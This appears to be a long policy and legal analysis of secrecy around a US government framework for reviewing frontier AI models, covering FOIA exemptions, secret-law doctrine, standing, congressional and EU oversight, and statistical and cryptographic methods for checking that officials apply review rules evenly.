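On legal authority, the government's index lists only a draft of the executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. The draft includes a discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, about authorities. The index lists no finished legal opinion on the framework. Officials may never have asked for one, or it may be in the files of an office that Protect Democracy didn't sue.

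The index also lists no record described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the withheld records as of early November.

### The four exemptions

A judge would review the refusal afresh rather than simply defer to the agencies. Under the usual approach, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado described it in another case, the court also reads the exemptions narrowly and makes the agency justify what it withheld. Since 2019, however, the Supreme Court has preferred a "fair reading" of the exemptions to a narrow one. Judges also tend to give a lot of weight to officials' predictions about national security.

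**Exemption 1** covers national security records that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. The main order, from 2009, allows classification only for certain subjects and only where disclosure could be expected to cause identifiable damage. It forbids classifying records to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

The White House official's August remark about "unclassified" things helps Protect Democracy but doesn't settle the matter. Officials may classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part and they consider each document individually. The court will therefore want to know who classified the framework and when.

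Who attended the briefing on 4 August also matters. If company staff without security clearances read the framework there, either it was unclassified that day or officials broke their own rules. This problem would not arise if the staff had clearances. Showing a document to a few companies does not usually destroy the exemption, because courts look for an official disclosure of the same information to the public.

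In its letter, the government warns of "grave damage to national security". The 2009 order's three classification levels are based on "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage", so the phrase matches none of them exactly.

Even if some passages qualify for withholding, the government has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. Axios reported in August that the framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks, intellectual property and limits on how the government may use a model. The claim that all seven pages are inseparable deserves some scepticism, because a clause confirming that the developer still owns an unreleased model would not help a thief the way a description of the room where officials keep it could.

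**Exemption 3** applies when another statute requires secrecy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the statutes that courts have accepted. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to withhold the framework and the messages. That law protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government, such as the address of a server used in an attack or a method of blocking it.

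The exemption is a poor fit for a rulebook that the government wrote itself. A list of a lab's customers doesn't look much like a threat indicator either. The exemption would work better for a passage that repeated a company's warning about a specific flaw.

In many intelligence cases, Exemptions 1 and 3 overlap almost completely. A U.S. Department of Justice summary (2025) describes one case in which the court asked, for both exemptions, whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The 2015 law protects something different, so the government can't establish Exemption 3 merely by showing that the framework relates to national security.

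**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information obtained from a person, a term that includes companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a newspaper wanted to know how much individual shops earned from food stamps. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

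A customer list probably meets that test, but the government's answer to the list is its own decision, not something it obtained from anyone. The judge could order the messages released without the customers' names. Suppose a lab submitted 30 names and officials cleared 20. Publishing those two numbers, and any reasons for the ten refusals, would show how much power officials had used without identifying any customer. The government hasn't claimed Exemption 4 for the framework itself, so it can't cite commercial secrecy to keep the framework private.

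**Exemption 5** covers communications within or between agencies that a private party couldn't obtain in ordinary litigation. The letter relies on three privileges, which cover officials' deliberations, lawyers' advice and presidential communications. The privilege for deliberations protects advice given before a decision, so that officials can argue frankly. It fits the draft executive order well, but fits the framework badly if officials had finished it by 31 July, as the White House announced. However, Forlini described the text shown to companies four days later as a draft.

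The exemption also requires the document to be internal. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court held that Indian tribes' letters to the department about how to share scarce water weren't internal, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft framework, and the same reasoning could apply to their comments. Legal advice also normally loses its protection when the client shows it to outsiders.

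The presidential communications privilege is a harder obstacle for Protect Democracy, because it can protect finished documents as well as drafts. In 2013, two judges in the Washington court that has this case ruled differently on whether presidential directives could be withheld. One let the NSA withhold a cybersecurity directive, reasoning that it wasn't an agency record. Two months later, the other ordered the release of a foreign aid directive that the White House had circulated widely within the government. She objected to the idea that a president could govern through what amounted to secret law. The AI framework circulated further than the foreign aid directive, since companies saw it too.

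The government often claims several exemptions for the same document so that it can still withhold the document if a court rejects one of them. In *Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law* (2026), filed in another case, it used the same combination of Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 to defend withholding a legal memorandum in full. Exemptions 3 and 5 look weak for the AI framework, so the result probably depends on Exemption 1.

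### The rule against secret law

FOIA also requires agencies to publish some documents without waiting for a request. They must publish substantive rules that apply generally, and general statements of policy, in the Federal Register. They must post online their final opinions, other policies they have adopted, and staff manuals that affect the public. If an agency fails to publish something required to be in the Federal Register, it can't use that material against a person who had no actual and timely notice of it.

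The Supreme Court explained the purpose of these duties in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975). The National Labor Relations Board handles complaints about unfair treatment of workers and unions. Its general counsel decides whether a complaint goes ahead, and nobody can appeal a refusal. The general counsel's office explained difficult decisions in memoranda to its regional staff. Sears, the retailer, wanted to read them because they showed how the office interpreted the law.

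The Court held that the office had to release memoranda that closed a case, because those were final decisions. Exemption 5 could still protect memoranda that sent a case forward, since they only started litigation. The Court reasoned that the exemption protects the discussion that leads to a policy, but not the "working law" that an agency applies.

A ruling that an AI model isn't covered ends the matter, so it resembles the memoranda that Sears won access to. A ruling that a model is covered leads to testing and possibly to negotiations, so the government could argue that it resembles the memoranda that Sears was denied. That argument would be weaker if the ruling itself delayed a release or decided which customers could use the model. The framework looks like working law if officials use it to decide how to treat the models they receive.

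*Sears* defeats only Exemption 5, so an agency may still withhold working law that it has properly classified. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FOIA lets a judge order an agency to give documents to the person who sued, but not to publish them for everyone. That limit would matter little here, since Protect Democracy intends to post whatever it receives.

### Can a voluntary framework be secret law?

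The government's best reply is that the framework is voluntary, so the seven pages are closer to the terms of a partnership than to a regulation. People object to secret law because it is unjust to punish someone for breaking a rule they couldn't read, and no one is punished under a voluntary framework.

This reply is good but incomplete. An article on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, but Protect Democracy can win without proving that, because FOIA also requires agencies to publish statements of policy, which usually bind nobody outside the agency. The memoranda in *Sears* likewise gave instructions to the board's own lawyers, not to employers.

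The framework also affects people who never volunteered. Even if a lab joined freely, a security start-up that wants early access to the lab's restricted model depends on officials to choose it as a trusted partner. The start-up has no agreement with the government and may never learn that officials turned it down.

Calling the framework a partnership would further weaken the government's claim to Exemption 5, because an agreement offered to OpenAI isn't a communication within the government. The claim is also weaker if the framework instead sets rules for officials, because it then looks like working law. In either case, the privilege for presidential communications might survive.

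### Public rulemaking

Outsiders wouldn't need FOIA to see the framework if officials had made it through ordinary rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite and consider public comments, then publish the final rule with an explanation. In March 2026, ONCD published a draft of its first FOIA regulations for public comment (the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026)), but the public had no such chance to comment on the rules for reviewing AI models.

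The government can avoid public comment in several ways. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, general statements of policy and rules about an agency's internal procedure. Agencies can also skip public comment for good cause, such as an emergency. The President isn't an agency under the act, so he didn't have to invite comments on the executive order.

The argument that the framework binds nobody is stronger against a claim that it needed public comment than it is under FOIA, because courts distinguish policy statements from rules that need comment mainly by whether they have binding effect. A framework that companies could refuse and officials could depart from would probably count as a policy statement. It would look more like a rule if officials treated every model that passed the threshold in the same fixed way. Judges can't easily tell which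 description is accurate without seeing the text.

Export controls are harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's work on them from public comment and ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that an order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers, but it generally can't ask a court to strike the order down just because the reasons were bad. The June directive, which gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply, used this export control authority.

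### Who can sue

To challenge a programme in federal court, a plaintiff must show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the government caused and the court could remedy. Plaintiffs can show this easily under FOIA because an agency's refusal to hand over a requested record is itself an injury. Protect Democracy can therefore sue over a refusal without building or buying AI models.

Without a law like FOIA, a general wish to know what the government is doing isn't enough to sue. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer argued that the Constitution required the government to publish the CIA's spending. The Supreme Court held that he had no standing because he shared his complaint with every other citizen.

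Secrecy makes injury harder to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. They lost because they couldn't show that this was about to happen, and the government didn't have to tell them whether it was. The security start-up would have the same difficulty, because it would need to show that officials had rejected it or that their criteria excluded it, and it has seen neither the decision nor the criteria.

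A developer whose model is restricted has the clearest standing to sue but also the most to lose, since it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release. Customers are less exposed to retaliation. Legion LegalTech sued the United States on 23 June, and Protect Democracy relies on that complaint in its court papers for the ninety-minute deadline. But the government lifted the controls a week later, and courts generally won't rule on a dispute that has ended. Courts make an exception for brief actions that are likely to recur against the same party, but a customer would find it difficult to prove that recurrence is likely without knowing when officials plan to act again.

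### The right to see unclassified evidence

A company that sues can sometimes force the government to show its evidence. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects, though the company had never seen the evidence against it.

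In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had taken Ralls' property without due process. Officials should have told the company what they planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government argued that Ralls had given up these rights by buying the projects without asking for approval first. The court disagreed, even though the law barred it from reviewing the President's security judgement itself.

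Anthropic could have made a similar argument in June, since it was already selling access to Fable 5 and the letter gave no specific reasons. But officials had discussed the evidence with the company, giving it much more information than Ralls had received, so the government might reply that Anthropic knew enough to respond.

The decision is less helpful in other AI cases. It doesn't extend to classified evidence, and a model's classified score on a hacking test may be the main evidence against it. A start-up that wants early access to another company's model has no property at stake. A rival that suspects favouritism has no right to see another company's file. A developer that delays its launch at the government's request would first have to prove that the government had taken something from it.

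### What a court found in the Pentagon's records

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much the public can learn when officials have to produce their records. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government justified the designation on security grounds.

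Anthropic sued, and in March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation. The Pentagon had recorded the company's hostile manner in the press as a reason for the designation, and Lin concluded that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. A court ruled against the designation in August 2026.

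Nobody outside the Pentagon could have established this from the designation alone, or from a list of designated companies. The case also shows why a regulator should record its reasons when it acts, because a judge can then compare them with the explanation that government lawyers give later.

The Pentagon's motives in that dispute don't prove anything about the Commerce Department's in June, since Commerce is a different department and had a specific report of a jailbreak. But outsiders have the same question about both actions. Anthropic complied with the June directive and negotiated an end to it, so the evidence behind the directive has stayed with the government.

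### Demands from Congress

FOIA's exemptions don't entitle agencies to withhold information from Congress. Committees can hold closed hearings and read classified papers, so they are suited to questions about thresholds. They can also issue subpoenas, but usually only if the majority agrees. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on a Republican-controlled committee, could ask the Commerce Department about CAISI's reports but couldn't compel an answer.

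An old statute lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency. In 2020 the appeals court in Washington allowed such a group to sue when an agency refused. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2023 after the members dropped their case, so it is unclear whether courts would enforce a similar demand today.

Enforcing an ordinary subpoena can take years. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. AI developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time.

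Congress has more leverage when the administration needs something from it. Gold Eagle relies on the liability protections in the 2015 information-sharing law, which were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's court papers. Congress could renew the protections on condition that officials publish the programme's terms. It has had more than one chance to do so, because it has extended the protections only for short periods since they lapsed in autumn 2025. The framework for reviewing models doesn't depend on these protections, but Congress could attach a similar condition to the agencies' funding.

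### Reasons and documents in the European Union

The EU's treaties require its institutions to give reasons for their legal acts. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, it must explain the decision in enough detail for the developer to contest it in court. The developer also has a right to see its own file, except for other people's confidential information. Unlike Ralls, it would not have to establish a property interest first.

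Rivals and researchers can use the EU's access-to-documents regulation of 2001, which is open to any citizen or resident. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this once. If the Commission refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the Ombudsman.

The exceptions resemble those in FOIA, but some work differently. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security or defence. If it withholds a document to protect commercial interests, legal advice or internal deliberations, it must also consider whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs them. FOIA has no such general test. EU courts let the Commission presume that releasing certain investigation files would do harm, and the Commission would probably argue that the same presumption should cover developers' files under the AI Act.

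European courts have been stricter about secret rules. In 2005 staff at Vienna airport removed a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, from a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU had listed the forbidden items in an annex to a regulation, and had kept the annex unpublished for security reasons. In 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that the annex couldn't impose obligations on individuals.

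An American passenger, John Gilmore, had less success with a similar complaint. In 2002 he refused to show identification at two airports and asked to see the rule requiring it, which the government kept secret. A federal appeals court read the rule in private and decided against him in 2006, partly because airline staff had told him what he had to do.

The European ruling would prevent officials from enforcing an unpublished AI rulebook against a developer. It would be less useful against a framework like the American one, which formally imposes no obligations.

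## Testing whether the rules are applied evenly

If Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit and posts the framework online, readers will know the American rules but not whether officials apply them in the same way to OpenAI and to a start-up. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) call this property "procedural regularity", meaning that officials decide each case by consistently applying an announced set of rules. They wrote mainly about decisions made with computers, such as which airline passengers to search. Even if the airport publishes its rule, a passenger may wonder whether she was chosen under that rule or on an official's whim.

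Outsiders can look for uneven treatment by redoing the officials' work, comparing how similar cases were decided, or counting outcomes. If the rule is kept secret, they can still check a sealed copy of it later.

### Replicating the official list

Replication means applying the published criteria to public data and comparing the results with the official list. For systemically important banks, the two match almost exactly. Outsiders have only rough estimates of AI models' training compute, so besides "covered" and "not covered" they need a third category for models too close to the threshold to classify.

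Suppose a research group checks 30 models against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and finds 12 clearly above, 10 clearly below and 8 too close to call. It should publish this sorting before looking at the official list, because otherwise it will be tempted to adjust doubtful estimates to match. Suppose the list includes 11 of the 12 models clearly above the threshold, 1 of the 10 clearly below it and 5 of the 8 uncertain ones. The group can then ask the Commission why one model above the threshold is missing and why one below it is listed. There may be good reasons for both, since the Commission can accept exceptions and can use its judgement to designate smaller models.

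The group can also check the eight close calls for a pattern. Suppose the five listed models came from small developers and the three unlisted ones came from large developers. If officials had picked five of the eight at random, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 56. Officials don't pick at random, so the split wouldn't prove bias, but the group would know which files to request.

Deadlines are the easiest rule for outsiders to check. If officials have 30 days to finish a review, anyone with the submission and decision dates can count the days without knowing anything about the model.

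Replication fails when the criterion is secret, as in the American review, or leaves much to judgement. Official errors are also easier to find when a company publishes its parameter and token counts, since a secretive company's models mostly end up in the "too close to call" group. If researchers find more official errors about open developers, the reason may therefore be the developers' openness rather than the officials' bias.

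### Comparing similar models

An outsider who can't apply the whole rule can still look for two similar models that officials treated differently. The law professor Ian Ayres tested car dealers this way in a 1991 study. Kroll and colleagues recount that women and minorities got worse prices than white men even when they all used the same negotiating strategy.

For AI models, a researcher needs the scores, the decisions and the dates. She should first list the features that could matter under the rule, such as hacking ability, safeguards and whether the weights are public. Then she should look for models from different developers that match on those features.

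When two models with similar scores are treated differently, the difference is suspicious only if both were on the same side of the threshold. Suppose one model solves 66% of the 285 puzzles in CTF Archive, one of CAISI's hacking tests, and another solves 70%. Officials clear the first in 5 days and hold the second for 30. The two models may be equally good at hacking, because a score near 70% on a test of that length has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. But if the threshold is 68%, officials applied their rule exactly as written. They could disclose which side each model was on without disclosing the threshold itself.

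The closest real pair is Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but they differ in at least two ways that could matter under a fair rule. Fable 5 was already on sale, and officials had a report of a specific jailbreak. Anthropic's own comparison of Fable 5 with rival models matched them on one exploit, not on overall hacking ability.

Comparing matched cases can reveal a difference in treatment without revealing its cause. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of online advertising in which changing a user's stated gender changed the job advertisements the user saw, but the researchers couldn't identify how. Similarly, if one AI developer waits 25 days longer than its rival, the cause might be favouritism, a tester's holiday or a missing form, and only the case file is likely to show which.

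### Counting who gets through on time

With more cases, outsiders can look for patterns. Suppose a regulator receives 8 models from large firms and 6 from small ones in a year. If it clears 7 of the large firms' models (88%) within 30 days but only 2 of the small firms' (33%), many people would call that discrimination.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily luck could produce such a gap. The test takes the totals as given: 14 models, of which officials cleared 9 on time. There are 2,002 ways to choose 9 models out of 14. The large firms get exactly 7 of the 9 places in 120 of those ways and 8 of them in 6. At the opposite extreme, they get only 3 places in 56 of the ways, which is also at least as unlikely as the actual result. So

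p = (120 + 6 + 56) / 2,002 ≈ 0.09

If firm size made no difference, a result at least this unusual would still occur about once in 11 years, which is a p-value of about 0.09. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they take a pattern seriously, so even a gap of 88% to 33% could be due to chance.

A single firm could also change the result, as the next table shows. The gap would be significant by the usual standard if one more small firm missed the deadline by a day, and the evidence would nearly disappear if one more met it.

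| Large firms cleared on time | Small firms cleared on time | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 0.24 |
| 7 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 0.09 |
| 7 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 0.03 |
| 14 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0.005 |

The last row has the same percentages as the original example but twice as many cases, which makes the evidence of a real gap strong. With only 14 cases, the test often misses real bias. If officials gave large firms an 88% chance and small firms a 33% chance, a year with 8 submissions from large firms and 6 from small ones would produce a p below 0.05 only about 39% of the time. A regulator's announcement of "no significant difference" after such a year would be very weak evidence that it treated both groups evenly.

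Pooling several years of data helps if the rules stay the same, but AI rules will probably change. Publishing the number of days each review took is also useful, since a review that ends on day 31 is very different from one that ends on day 200.

An overall figure can hide what happens to a small group. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculates how large an ordinary random sample an auditor of an AI system needs to check small groups separately. If a group accounts for 1% of cases, the sample has to be 100 times as large as the number of cases needed from that group. By the same arithmetic, researchers who need 30 start-up cases have to wait for about 300 submissions if start-ups make a tenth of them.

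#### Who applies at all

More data wouldn't remove the problem of selection, because large and small firms may submit different kinds of model. Suppose the large firms submitted 6 routine updates and 2 new models, and officials cleared all 6 updates and 1 of the new models on time. The small firms submitted 1 update and 5 new models, and officials cleared the update and 1 of the new models. The totals are still 7 of 8 and 2 of 6. But officials cleared every update from both groups, so the only difference is in new models, where they cleared 1 of 2 from large firms and 1 of 5 from small ones. Those numbers are too small to show much about whether officials treated the two groups evenly.

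The mix of firms that apply can also hide bias. If small firms hear that the process is slow, only those with the simplest models may apply. Officials could then clear small and large firms' models equally fast while treating small firms worse, because simpler models should take less time to review. If 4 start-ups give up after waiting 60 days and the regulator counts only completed reviews, its figures will look better because they leave out those waits. Researchers therefore need the dates of every request, including pending and withdrawn ones.

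With about a dozen cases a year, written reasons are more useful than statistics. In the first example, officials were late with one large firm's model and four small firms' models, and a researcher could read all five explanations in an afternoon. If two start-ups waited because their forms lacked a compute estimate, she could check whether officials had cleared a large firm's model despite the same omission. Finding one such case would be better evidence of uneven treatment than a p-value of 0.09.

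Officials can write misleading reasons, but they must keep them consistent with the reasons they gave in other cases, which gets harder as the number of cases grows.

### Sealing a secret rule

If the NSA didn't publish its threshold, an outsider would worry that officials might see a rival's score of 64 and then claim that the threshold had been 63 all along. The NSA could rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The commitment uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short digital fingerprint. Changing "62" to "63" gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

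The procedure has five steps:

1. Before it tests any model, the regulator writes down its rule, such as "A model is covered if it scores 62 or more on test version B, taking the best of ten attempts."
2. It adds a long random string to the end of the text.
3. It calculates the hash of the whole text and publishes that hash with the date. Kroll and colleagues suggest a newspaper or the Federal Register.
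4. It reviews models under the rule.
5. On a date fixed in advance, it publishes the rule and the random string. Anyone can calculate the hash again and see whether it matches.

The random string stops people from guessing the secret. Without it, a developer who knew the wording, and knew that the threshold was a whole number from 0 to 100, could hash all 101 versions in less than a second and see which one matched. A random string of 256 bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try.

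The sealed text has to include the threshold, the test version and the number of attempts. Otherwise officials could keep the threshold at 62 and switch to a harder test for a company they liked.

A matching hash proves that officials didn't change the rule after they sealed it, but not that the rule was sensible. Officials could seal "Every model from Anthropic is covered" and open it a year later, and the hash would still match. People could then read the rule and object to it, but the company would already have spent a year under it. Kroll and colleagues likewise warn that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy.

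Officials could also cheat by sealing several rules, for example by publishing separate hashes for thresholds of 50, 60 and 70, and later opening whichever one suited them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) studies this trick in a related setting. The owner of a secret test wants to show outsiders that its questions are good. The owner seals every question, and a public source of random numbers then picks which ones to reveal. If 10 of 1,000 questions are faulty and the owner must reveal 100, there is about a 35% chance that none of the faulty ones are revealed. If the owner can secretly make five attempts and show the best, that chance rises to 88%.

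Their remedy is to agree on a name for each commitment in advance and have independent servers accept only one commitment under each name. A regulator could more simply number its sealed rules and keep only one in force at a time.

The regulator might also refuse to open the commitment, or claim to have lost the random string needed to open it. Outsiders would then know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing contents, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. That would work better if a statute required officials to open the commitment by a set date.

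The White House could have sealed its framework with little effort on the day officials finished it. A judge reading the document in private could then have checked whether it had changed since.

### Proving that a decision followed the rule

Opening a sealed rule after a year doesn't help a developer whose model officials are holding now. A zero-knowledge proof could help sooner, because it lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard classroom example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without either disclosing her wealth.

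Kroll and colleagues would have officials publish separate sealed commitments to the rule, the facts and the outcome of every decision, along with a proof that applying the rule to the facts gives that outcome. If every decision in a year refers to the same sealed rule, outsiders know that officials used one rule throughout, even though outsiders can't read it. For an AI regulator, the proof would show that a hidden score was above or below a hidden threshold. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park also design public audits for cases where both the records and the rules are secret.

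Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built a prototype system for making secret surveillance orders in American courts more accountable. A judge who lets the police demand somebody's emails usually seals the order so the suspect doesn't find out. Judges often forget to unseal these orders, and the public can't easily tell whether the police asked the email company for more than the judge allowed. In 2016 a prosecutor in Brooklyn was arrested for forging judges' signatures so she could spy on a love interest.

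In their system, the judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The police post a commitment to their request and a proof that the email address in it is the one the judge approved. The company does something similar for the data it hands over. Each proof is 287 bytes long. Creating one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took well under a second. The system can also add up figures from many courts without any court showing the others its own. Doing this for 1,000 simulated judges took less than 20 seconds.

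An AI regulator would have far fewer cases than the courts, so the computation required wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Making sure that the sealed facts are true is harder. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make people record events honestly, so they rely partly on the participants to watch each other. For example, an email company can report a police request that doesn't match the ledger.

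That safeguard is weakest against favouritism. A developer that knew its true score was 55 would complain if officials recorded 65, but one whose true score was 65 would have no reason to complain if they recorded 55. Nobody else would see the score, and the proof would correctly show that 55 is below the threshold.

Consistent rules can also produce unequal results. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. Kim writes about discrimination against people, but rules can affect companies unequally too. Requiring every developer to have a secure testing facility would burden a start-up more than OpenAI.

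### Tests that neither side can see into

Outsiders would have more reason to trust a sealed score if they knew how testers produced it. Since 2025, researchers have made progress on verifiable evaluations, in which a computer certifies which model took which test and what it scored.

The most practical method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The hardware signs a statement of exactly which software it ran. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads an encrypted test. The computer runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test.

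If the records for two companies contain the same test hash, outsiders know that both companies' models took the same test, even though the questions have not been published. This addresses the worry that officials might give a favoured company an easier test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts the idea to grant decisions, where a rejected applicant or an appeal board would do the checking.

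Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the protected memory. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The researchers expected newer graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the cost difference to about five times. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

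Google used such chips in August 2026 for a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their questions. The evaluators were AVERI, an auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, using software from the non-profit OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The Google pilot was an advance because both sides had confidential material to protect. But it tested a small model from 2025, and Google had much stronger ones by then.

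The American government could use the same approach. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on tests in which the models, data or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. Signing a research agreement is still far from using the method to review covered models.

Secure hardware also has weaknesses. Everyone has to trust the company that made it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the party that launches the protected machine can also switch it off. A developer could in theory abandon a run and ask for another, so the public record should count unfinished runs. The developer might also sell a different version of the model from the one it submitted. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes it as feasible with current methods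 to prove which version of a model is running.

A zero-knowledge proof of the test itself would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but it takes much more computation than a proof that compares two numbers, because it has to cover every calculation inside the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time at almost 15 minutes for a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving one such pass for each of the 285 puzzles in CTF Archive would keep a chip busy for more than two and a half days, and a model usually needs many passes to solve a puzzle. In September, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs.

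This may change quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a company's report of 53 tokens a second on one chip for Gemma 4 31B, a larger model. At that speed, proving a short safety test would be practical, though a regulator would still have to trust whoever designed the test.

### Reviewers who read everything

Somebody still has to check whether the sealed facts are true and whether the secret rule makes sense. Governments often give this job to reviewers who can read classified files and report publicly. A judge can also read secret records in private, but only when somebody sues, and only the records in that case. The table compares three kinds of reviewer.

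| Reviewer | Access | Tenure | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records, though some agency heads can block an inquiry on national security grounds, with notice to Congress | For the largest agencies, no fixed term; the President can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | They post their audit reports online without the classified parts |
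| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most federal agencies' records, with exceptions for some intelligence files; it can sue for access | Its head serves one 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them | It publishes most reports itself and sends classified ones to Congress |
| Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | Secret files, through security clearance and official cooperation | The Home Secretary appoints them for a renewable term, usually three years | Annual reports, which the Home Secretary must lay before Parliament |

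An inspector general can check whether rules are applied evenly in ways that outsiders can't. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to spy on Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Page's supporters thought the FBI had singled him out. The inspector general then looked at 29 applications about other people. The supporting files were missing for 4, and the other 25 all had apparent errors or poorly supported facts. This suggested that carelessness was widespread, but the second check was less thorough, so it didn't rule out special treatment of Page.

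Inspectors general are easy to remove, however. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without the required notice. A judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law, but the judge didn't reinstate them.

Inspectors general also don't cover every office involved in the American AI review. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the NSA each have one, but the Office of the National Cyber Director is part of the White House, which doesn't. That office received the customer lists behind the messages on trusted partners. Inspectors general could work together, as five did in 2009 for a joint report on President Bush's secret surveillance programme, but they might still miss records held only by the White House.

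The GAO's head has the most secure job of the three. The GAO can also test an office by posing as an applicant. In 2014 it applied online or by phone for subsidised health insurance under 12 invented identities, and the government approved 11 of them. It could send an AI office the same model description under two company names, one famous and one unknown, and compare the answers. This would repeat the car dealer study, except that the GAO could then read the office's files to find out why any answers differed.

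The GAO has also had trouble getting information from the White House. In 2002 it sued to find out whom Vice President Cheney's energy task force had met. A court dismissed the case because the GAO's head had no standing to sue, and the GAO didn't appeal.

Britain's reviewer has fewer formal powers but a clear duty to report every year, so the government can't avoid scrutiny even if nobody asks for an inquiry. In his reports, David Anderson, who held the post from 2011 to 2017, considered whether police at ports stopped too many people from ethnic minorities. He argued that the people stopped should be compared with the terrorists who pass through the ports, not with travellers in general. That is sound in principle, but nobody can measure that group of terrorists well. An AI reviewer would have a similar problem in deciding which models officials should have restricted.

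A good reviewer for an AI regime would serve a long term, as the head of the GAO does, and report every year, as Britain requires. The reviewer would also have a legal right to see the files of every office involved, including those in the White House. The reviewer should choose the wording of the public report, and officials should have to give a reason for each passage they remove.

If the regime handles 20 models a year, the reviewer should read every file. If officials treated 3 of the 20 unfairly, a reviewer who read 5 files at random would miss all three cases about 40% of the time. If there were also 300 requests for rulings, a sample would be enough. If officials mishandled 15 of those requests, a reviewer who read 30 at random would find at least one of the 15 about 80% of the time.

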